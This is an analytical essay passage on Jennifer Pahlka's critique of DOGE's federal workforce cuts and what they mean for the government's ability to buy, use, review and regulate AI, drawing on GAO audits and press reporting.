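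Treasury officials told Reuters that enforcement revenue rose 12% in the first five months of fiscal 2026 (*Tax enforcement weakened after Trump job cuts, IRS data shows*, Hawaii Tribune-Herald). CPA Practice Advisor (2026) reported that total tax collections reached a record $5.6 trillion that year, but enforcement brings in less than 2% of tax revenue, so the record total is weak evidence about the effect of the cuts. The 12% rise is better evidence for the administration, but much of that money comes from existing unpaid balances, while audits often take years to bring in revenue. TIGTA expects the effects of the staff cuts "to become more apparent over time."

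So the IRS has kept collecting taxes but lost much of its capacity to audit them. That loss supports what Pahlka said about specialized knowledge, since the agency has replaced few of the people who left. GAO could not tell how many of the 127,000 people hired across government in 2025 were returning employees, so it is unclear how much expertise other agencies have regained.

### "Ate dessert first"

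Pahlka published her fullest criticism, "What DOGE didn't do," on June 4, 2025, days after Musk left. She had interviewed current and former DOGE employees, and most told her they had joined to write code. Part of DOGE's plan was to cut contracts and have the government write more of its own software. The blog post *Jennifer Pahlka on What Doge Did* (2025) quotes her calling this "actually very wise — and long overdue." She knew of a few teams that had gained staff, fired poor contractors and got better results, but most teams had lost their contracts "without much of a plan."

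The software was also supposed to replace employees, but they left before it existed. "They cut the workforce without cutting the work," she wrote. Laws, regulations and internal procedures determine most of what an agency has to do, and they stay in force when people leave. The remaining staff must do more, neglect some tasks or pay contractors to help.

Her precedent was Al Gore's reinventing-government program of the 1990s. The Jackpot's *What DOGE Didn't Do* quotes John Kamensky, who worked on that program, from an interview with the newsletter Statecraft. He said the reformers had hoped that agencies would simplify their personnel and purchasing rules and then need fewer staff, but Congress "ate dessert first" by cutting the staff and leaving the rules alone. Many of the same workers ended up on contractors' payrolls, which Statecraft's interviewer called a "dark matter version of the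 federal workforce."

Pahlka argued that DOGE didn't build much software because building it in government is very hard. A team can wait many months for the security approval it needs to launch a website. When DOGE's staff found this out, she wrote, "instead of trying to make it easier, they decided not to bother." She thought they had less excuse than earlier reformers because Republicans controlled the White House and Congress, some moderate Democrats were willing to help, and DOGE could have told compliance officers to interpret the rules more reasonably. In March 2025 Statecraft had reported that DOGE had "remarkable freedom of action," but that its people often arrived at an agency with no specific mandate "except to poke around."

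She repeated the criticism to Big Think late in 2025. By then she had heard that DOGE's leaders had discussed clearing out old rules before they chose the easier job of cutting staff.

The administration as a whole did change some rules. An April 2025 executive order requires agencies to certify, before a probationary employee's trial period ends, that they should keep the employee. In August 2026 OPM issued a final rule that sharply limits probationary employees' right to appeal a dismissal, according to Legis1. These changes may outlast DOGE, but they make it easier to remove people without reducing the work.

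### What DOGE saved

The savings audit includes a clear example of cutting a contract without reducing the work. The Air Force managed a contract to modernize financial systems at the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency and cut the contract's value by more than $28 million, which DOGE listed as savings. The Air Force then extended the contract by six months and gave the same company a new $27.4 million contract, without competition, to finish the work.

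That item was part of the $110 billion DOGE claimed from canceled contracts, grants and leases. DOGE said it calculated contract savings by subtracting what the government had committed so far from the most the contract could cost. This counts money the government might never have spent. For example, DOGE claimed $4 billion from one Air Force technology contract after the Air Force lowered the contract's spending ceiling by $3.75 billion. The contract is still running, and the Air Force can raise the ceiling again.

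DOGE described every contract on its list as terminated, but GAO found no termination in federal records for contracts that accounted for $27.4 billion of the claimed savings. Those records may slightly overstate the problem. State Department officials told GAO that layoffs at the US Agency for International Development had left several thousand terminations there unrecorded.

GAO did find some real savings. Agencies had taken back $77.8 million across 21 contracts that it examined closely, but about $50 million of that came from an inactive COVID-19 testing contract for which DOGE had claimed no savings. The sample is too small to show how much DOGE saved overall. Total federal spending doesn't show this either, since it rose in 2025 partly because safety-net programs grew.

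### How to cut the work: the Paperwork Reduction Act

In April 2025, two months before her essay on DOGE, Pahlka (2025) argued in two posts in her newsletter, *Eating Policy*, that the Paperwork Reduction Act "needs to go." She thought the law was wasting the time of the staff who remained.

Congress passed the Act to limit how many forms the government makes people fill in. An agency that wants to ask ten or more people the same questions must first estimate the total time they will spend answering. A 15-minute form with 20,000 expected responses counts as 5,000 hours. The agency must then take public comments and get approval from the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs, part of the White House budget office. This usually takes six to nine months, according to The Jackpot's *The Paperwork Reduction Act*. Buck complains in an essay for the Good Science Project that even a voluntary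 survey on whether a drug program worked can take nine months to clear. GAO counted 8,613 approved requests that agencies had submitted in the two years to April 2024.

Pahlka argued that a smaller workforce has to be more careful about how it spends its time. Suppose a team of ten needs two people to handle these requests, which leaves eight for everything else. If the agency cuts the team to seven and the law stays the same, five are left. A 30% cut in staff then reduces the number of people available for other work by 37.5%. The delay also discourages a test-and-learn approach, because a team may wait longer for permission to survey users than the survey would take.

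DOGE had a chance to notice the problem. Its own online recruitment form probably violated the Act, according to the report that The Jackpot excerpts. Ignoring the law in one case saved DOGE some time, but every other agency still had to comply.

Some reformers who dislike the current process would still keep a version of the Paperwork Reduction Act. Mechanick (2025), in *How to fix the Paperwork Reduction Act*, a paper from Pahlka's own think tank, agrees that the Act undermines its purposes but explains how to design a better one. Shapiro, in *Two Key Steps to Get Rid of the Sludge*, wants the administration to reinvigorate the Act and use it against needless paperwork. They have a point, because the Act is also a check on the forms that people complete to get benefits. GAO reviewed 51 benefit-related requests, each of which would take the public at least 75,000 hours. Repeal would save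 staff time but could leave applicants with longer forms unless Congress replaced the Act with another check.

### The defense of DOGE's record

The administration's main defense of the staff cuts is that most people chose to leave. Kupor put the voluntary share at 92%, according to FEDmanager's *OPM Reports 317,000 Fed Departures in 2025, DoD Largest Drop in Number*. OPM also said the hiring freeze kept the government focused on "core statutory responsibilities and administration priorities." GAO later put resignations and retirements at 83% of departures.

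This is a fair response to the claim that the government fired most of those who left, but it does not address Pahlka's criticism. An agency loses the same knowledge whether an expert resigns or is dismissed, and broad resignation offers gave managers less control over which skills they lost.

Pahlka gave DOGE some credit. She agreed with it that government relies too much on contractors. She thought it had made civil servants more willing to take risks in a system that had often been "careful to the point of negligence," though she called some of DOGE's carelessness heartbreaking. She did not blame Musk for all the staff cuts, pointing out that Russell Vought, the White House budget director, had wanted a much smaller workforce long before Musk arrived.

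### Missing records

Some possible failures left too few records to investigate. On April 14, 2025, a technology worker at the National Labor Relations Board, which handles disputes between employers and unions, told Congress that DOGE staff had accessed and possibly removed sensitive data. GAO (2026) found that DOGE staff on loan to the board did not access its systems between April 16 and July 25. That period starts two days after the complaint, so the finding does not cover the events the worker alleged.

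GAO could not fully verify even that finding. The board deleted the DOGE team's accounts in August 2025, before the auditors asked to see the systems, according to a Wired article quoted in beSpacific's *Federal Investigators Say Certain DOGE Records Were Deleted* (2026). The board's inspector general was still investigating in July 2026.

The auditors also struggled to establish who had worked for DOGE. In August 2026 GAO identified 206 people who had held DOGE positions in the president's executive office, at least 128 of whom had left those posts by the end of January. FedScoop reported that GAO obtained training and disclosure records for only 64, of whom 18 had completed training in managing government records. The White House, Musk and federal agencies did not fully cooperate with the inquiry, according to NOTUS's *Congress' Watchdog Is Still Struggling to Get Answers on DOGE*.

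## What do the cuts mean for government's ability to use and oversee AI?

More than 17,000 information technology and telecommunications workers left the federal government in 2025, the same year that the White House told agencies to adopt AI faster. How much those departures matter depends on whether government is using AI in its own work (to sort claims or draft letters, for instance), buying and supervising AI systems, or regulating the companies that make them. Pahlka talks mostly about using and buying. In *AI meets the cascade of rigidity*, Pahlka (2024) limits her argument to "exclusively the use of AI within government operations." In *Testimony of Jennifer Pahlka*, Pahlka (2024) told a Senate committee that AI safety experts were better placed than she was to discuss constraints.

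### Buying AI like pencils and cars

"We were bad at technology before AI," Pahlka told FedScoop in November 2024, and she expected government to be bad at AI "for all the same reasons." Most of those reasons concern purchasing. In her Senate testimony she said that leaders of both parties had mistaken the digital revolution for a change of tools, so agencies became expert at buying tools. They often spend several years writing requirements, then invite bids and accept a finished product. Most of the team leaves once the software launches, and few people inside the agency can adapt it when needs change.

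Pahlka gives the example of Jez Humble, an engineer at 18F who tried to buy cloud computing. Customers pay for cloud computing as they use it, but the contracting officer needed a fixed quantity. After two hours, the officer explained that when the government orders 100 sandbags, it gets 100 sandbags. Humble eventually got his cloud services, but on worse terms than a private company would have had.

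AI fits this system even less well. A model developed on one hospital's patients can perform very differently at another hospital, or at the same one as its patients change. The buyer has to keep testing the model after the purchase, which takes staff who know what it is for and can tell when it is going wrong. Those staff also need the agency's own data, and some vendors charge extra for access to it.

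Pahlka saw how scarce such staff were in 2020, when she worked on California's backlog of unemployment claims. A colleague told her that a handful of the department's 5,000 employees understood individual pieces of its computer systems, but nobody understood how the pieces worked together. Many people understood the request for bids on a replacement, which had been under way for eleven years. Pahlka wrote that when someone asks officials in that position what they might use AI for, most ask their vendors, and the result is a new contract rather than a new hire.

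In March 2025, Tyler Cowen asked Jennifer Pahlka on Conversations with Tyler whether AI would lead to mass privatization through procurement. She thought it could go either way. Software and operations are merging, so a company that supplies the software may end up running the program too. Or AI could finally force government to build the skills it has always needed. She said people around Musk were "right" to be astonished at how little technical competence agencies had in-house.

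The cuts that followed make the second outcome harder to reach. DOGE canceled contracts, but the administration also closed 18F. An agency that loses its engineers can still sign a contract with an AI company, but it has fewer people to judge what it is buying.

In 2026, Pahlka said in ChinaTalk's *State Capacity for the AI Era* that AI coding tools had made software far cheaper to write, but that federal and state contracts did not account for the drop. She expected that government would not pay less for decades and would probably pay more in the short run, though she gave no figures to support this forecast. If she is right about the falling cost, a few engineers can now build what used to take a large contractor, so dismissing a small in-house team costs the government more than it once did.

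### The Biden AI order and the cascade of rigidity

President Joe Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI directed agencies to consult the public about their AI systems, study the effects on different groups, and let people appeal an AI's decision and opt out. Pahlka found each of these requirements reasonable on paper, but she worried about what would happen as each layer of the bureaucracy made them stricter.

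She had seen it happen with computer security. The federal security law lists about 300 controls, and a development team is supposed to pick the ones that suit its software. The officials who must sign off usually can't judge which ones those are, and a compliance officer gains nothing by approving fewer than all of them. So teams implement all 300, which can add months or years and leaves less time for testing, and the software ends up less secure.

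Similar things were already happening with AI. An official in charge of a health data program told researchers that certain programs could not use "algorithms," which would have ruled out basic statistics, though someone eventually corrected the mistake. The Postal Service has used machines to read handwritten addresses since the 1960s, and Pahlka asked whether the order would now require it to let people opt out.

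Her best-known example is the equity study, which examines whether a system treats different groups fairly. She told FedScoop that these studies were taking "an average of four years." Her essay from two months earlier doesn't support that figure. It gives four years as GAO's average for making a regulation through public notice and comment. She wrote that equity studies can also take years, but that averages are "hard to calculate" because so many are unfinished.

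The essay has better evidence for her point. An earlier Biden order required agencies to file plans for advancing racial equity, and 21 of the 25 agencies in one review reported serious problems getting the data. Older safeguards explain much of this. The Privacy Act restricts what agencies can do with personal information, and the Paperwork Reduction Act slows their requests for more. These laws can keep an agency from learning who its users are, so it may be unable to show that an AI system is fair.

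At least one rule turned out less strict than Pahlka had feared. Draft guidance from the White House budget office implied that agencies should consider dropping an AI system after negative public feedback, but a later version clarified that such feedback did not automatically end a project. Pahlka still thought nervous officials would treat negative feedback as a veto.

Pahlka wanted the incoming administration to make the studies quicker and easier, rather than "just rescind the whole thing." Trump rescinded the order on his first day. By her argument, that alone should not have helped much. She compared the debate over strict and loose rules to obsessing over the safety features of cars while neglecting driver education. Agencies then lost many of the people who knew how to use AI.

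### What AI can do with 7,119 pages

Pahlka mainly hopes that AI will help government shed old rules. Her recurring example is New Jersey's unemployment insurance program, which dates from 1935 and has 7,119 pages of active regulations. Such rules take years to learn, and one claims processor in California called himself "the new guy" after 17 years. New Jersey's staff can manage the complexity in a quiet year, but in a crisis claims can rise ten- or twentyfold, and nobody can train new people quickly enough.

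A large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, can search all those pages, such as for every place where the rules require a handwritten signature, and draft a shorter version. It can also help staff trace a supposed rule to its source. On a 2026 UX Magazine podcast, Pahlka said she doubts that any law requires the fax machines the IRS still uses. She suspects that a 1980s memo called for highly secure transmission, that someone took this to mean fax, and that the interpretation became "folk law," which people obey because they believe it is real.

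Governments have begun to try this. Pahlka told Big Think that reformers used language models to count the boards, commissions and mandatory reports in San Francisco's 16-million-word municipal code. New York State is working with a Stanford lab run by Daniel Ho, who has written to the budget office with Pahlka about AI rules. Stanford Law School's *Fax and Telegram?* quotes Ho warning that some reports matter even if few people read them, while others are vestiges. The Recoding America team is working with two states that Pahlka would not name, so far on what she calls "baby steps," such as tackling unnecessary signatures.

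The harder part is political. Pahlka told ChinaTalk that AI "can rewrite the law, but it cannot get that law passed." States share control of unemployment insurance with the federal Department of Labor, so no state can simplify the program alone. Almost every bad rule also benefits someone. The interviewer guessed that government could fix about 80% of the problem before reaching real ideological disputes. Pahlka liked the number but said vested interests had some influence even over that 80%, though much less.

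Checking why unemployment claimants left their last job takes effort, and Pahlka thinks AI could help legislators ask whether the check gets more people back to work. Even if it doesn't, some legislators would want to keep it because they think people who quit should not be paid, and no analysis of employment outcomes will settle that. Pahlka told UX Magazine that lawmakers often agree on procedures because they can't agree on a goal.

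In January 2024, Pahlka warned the Senate against the easier option of leaving the 7,119 pages alone and having AI interpret them. She testified that this was "appealing in the short term and very dangerous in the long term" because programs could become so complex that algorithms dealt with each other without human involvement. A reviewer can check a machine's decision only against rules the reviewer can understand. Reviewers also need to understand the rules when AI is used to simplify them. A model may drop an exception that protects a small group of claimants, and the person most likely to notice is an experienced employee of the kind who left in large numbers in 2025.

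### AI and public employees' jobs

Pahlka expects AI to displace some public employees, but wants government to move people to better work where it can. In March 2025 she told Cowen that staff who handle food-assistance claims spend their time on paperwork when they could be talking to the people they serve. Cowen replied that advanced AI would soon do the talking as well, and more fairly. She said the prospect was "disrupting my thinking" but that people would still find needs that government doesn't meet today. She told the Senate that the present food-assistance system gets one in six eligibility decisions wrong in substance, and that counting procedural errors raises the rate to 44%.

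Pahlka opposes laws that freeze public servants' jobs. She told ChinaTalk that New York had passed a law under which "you cannot change a public servant's job because of AI." She understood the reasoning but called the law a "terrible mistake" that could widen the gap between public and private services, and she hoped competition from neighboring states would force New York to reconsider. She appears to have meant the LOADinG Act, which the Manhattan Institute's *New York's LOADinG Act* also treats as a barrier to adopting AI.

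DOGE has made this argument harder to win by cutting staff before it had the software to replace them. Workers who saw this have good reason to want a legal guarantee rather than a promise of better jobs. Pahlka's plan also depends on those workers, because she wants frontline staff to use AI to challenge pointless rules.

She also sees AI as a disruption from outside government. She told Big Think in late 2025 that AI would change society and that government had a duty to keep pace. In 2026 she said the world that unemployment insurance serves was "changing dramatically right now." She did not predict mass layoffs, but if AI caused them, the claims would go to the program she considers least able to handle a surge.

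### Human review after the cuts

Agencies often promise to keep a human in the loop, meaning that a person reviews an AI system's output before it takes effect. In October 2026 Rudolf Rojas, an information technology program manager and security lead at the Department of Agriculture, called this "untenable" because "we just don't have the resources anymore" (Will 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts*). About 30% of the department's employees left in 2025, and Rojas said it was short of contract support too.

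Rojas would give AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own, minimal access to the department's systems, run them behind strong network defenses and monitor them continuously. For routine work, this may be safer than having a tired employee approve hundreds of outputs a day. The plan would need fewer reviewers but more of the security engineers who are hardest to hire, because skilled people would have to set the permissions, watch the monitoring and step in.

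This is Pahlka's complaint about cutting the workforce without cutting the work, applied to AI, since the duty to review remained after the reviewers left. However, this is one official's view, and an adviser at Customs and Border Protection spoke in favor of human review at the same event. FedScoop's *After broad workforce cuts, Treasury unit looks to add new IT talent* (2026) reports that the head of the Treasury's shared services center did too, two weeks later, although the Treasury has lost 33,000 people since Trump returned to office, nearly 2,200 of them in technology management.

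### Hiring technologists again

That Treasury center is now recruiting technology staff, and the rest of the government is trying to do the same. "This government has starved for talent," Kupor said at a July 2026 graduation for young technologists (Robles (2026), in *U.S. Digital Corps graduates largest class of fellows yet*). Days later, OPM told agencies to put technology recruiting at the center of their staffing plans and set a goal that at least 33% of outside hires be early-career workers (Newhouse (2026), in *OPM tells agencies to put tech recruiting at the center*).

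The main program is Tech Force, which OPM launched in December 2025 to bring early-career technologists into government for two years. It aimed for 1,000 people in its first group. By May it had hired about 200, but only 10 had started work. About 500 had started by mid-November, according to FedScoop's *Scott Kupor says OPM has 500 Tech Force engineers* (2026). Kupor said the program was "going really well." Those 500 amount to about one recruit for every 34 technology workers who left in 2025, though agencies also hire outside the program.

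The delays support what Pahlka says about hiring. The Energy Department's chief information officer complained of lengthy onboarding. Pete Waterman, who runs the government's security program for cloud services, wrote in a post that the legal preference for veterans had made Tech Force hiring difficult. He spent time on administrative leave because of the post. Tech Force centralized applications, but it could not change the laws and agency procedures that apply to candidates afterward.

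Recruits on two-year terms are also a partial substitute for the people who left. They may know more about AI than their predecessors, but they will not know how an old benefits system fits together, and many will leave around the time they have learned it.

### AI in rulemaking, and the case for procedure

The Department of Transportation has gone further than most agencies in handing work to AI. In January 2026 ProPublica reported that the department planned to draft regulations with Google's Gemini. "We want good enough," its general counsel, Gregory Zerzan, told staff, according to meeting notes. Zerzan said a draft should take no more than 20 minutes, and wanted rules ready for White House review within 30 days. In a demonstration, Gemini produced a document that looked like a proposed rule but seemed to lack the regulatory text. The presenter said staff would catch errors. The department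 had lost nearly 4,000 of its 57,000 employees by then, including more than 100 attorneys.

Drafting errors can reach the courts. Former federal officials warned that judges might overturn rules made with AI, according to SEJ's *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* (2026). Bridget Dooling, a law professor at Ohio State University, also sees a danger that nobody will find out that AI was used. To challenge a regulation because AI made the policy choices, a person has to know that AI wrote it, but agencies don't disclose this for particular rules, and the legal presumption that officials act properly helps to hide it. Dooling's abstract in Legal Theory Blog's *Dooling on Outside Helpers, Rulemaking, and the Presumption of Regularity* (2026) lists "ongoing political hostility towards proceduralism" among the causes.

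Dooling does not mention Pahlka there, but the charge could apply to her. Reformers who spend years telling the public that procedure is the problem may make it easier for an administration to drop the procedures that let outsiders check its work. Others argue for oversight more broadly. Brown (2026), in *The Live, Dangerous, Lopsided Experiment of AI in Government*, argues that AI is worsening existing problems of transparency and accountability. Nelson, in *Disrupting the Disruption Narrative*, calls governance an "essential component" of AI innovation rather than an impediment to it.

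Pahlka wants safeguards, but "the right number and size of them," she told UX Magazine. She called auditors and inspectors "very important," but complained that they check whether an agency followed procedure and rarely ask whether the program works. Her 2024 essay says that government needs constraints on AI and should not loosen them too far. She also wants AI to suggest simpler rules that Congress then debates and enacts, a very different process from a department producing regulations in bulk.

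The Transportation plan exposes a weakness in her theory. In 2024 she predicted that constraints on AI would push agencies toward excessive caution and "irresponsible lack of use." That prediction fits a compliance officer who fears blame, but not a political appointee who wants as many rules as possible and can ignore the compliance officer. When leaders are in a hurry, the bureaucracy's caution may be one of the few things slowing them down.

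Requiring agencies to disclose when AI has drafted a regulation would address part of Dooling's concern with little extra work. By Pahlka's theory, even this requirement would grow until staff had to certify their use of trivial tools such as spell-checkers. She would judge safeguards by whether, taken together, they stop a program from delivering what it was meant to. That test is sensible, but it favors cutting safeguards, because an agency can count the hours a safeguard takes more easily than the mistakes it prevents.

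### Regulating AI companies

Pahlka has said much less about regulating AI companies. She told Cowen in March 2025 that AI was the first technology of its importance that had not come out of US government research, and that officials "don't really even understand it." The first claim is too strong, since public grants supported earlier academic work on neural networks, but private companies did build the models that agencies now buy. She said the country still had to sort out the relationship between those companies and the government, but did not say how.

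One can reasonably infer that the cuts weaken regulation too, because regulators need many of the same skills as good buyers, such as testing a system, questioning its maker and noticing when it changes. The Federation of American Scientists, where Pahlka is also a senior fellow, makes a similar point about the states, which are passing AI laws without the expertise to carry them out.

Pahlka's case against procedure does not apply in the same way to rules for companies. The cascade of rigidity describes what happens to instructions inside a bureaucracy, and she told UX Magazine that people mean "wildly different things" by deregulation. She wants fewer constraints on what government can do for the public, but she is much less keen on letting companies pollute more quickly.
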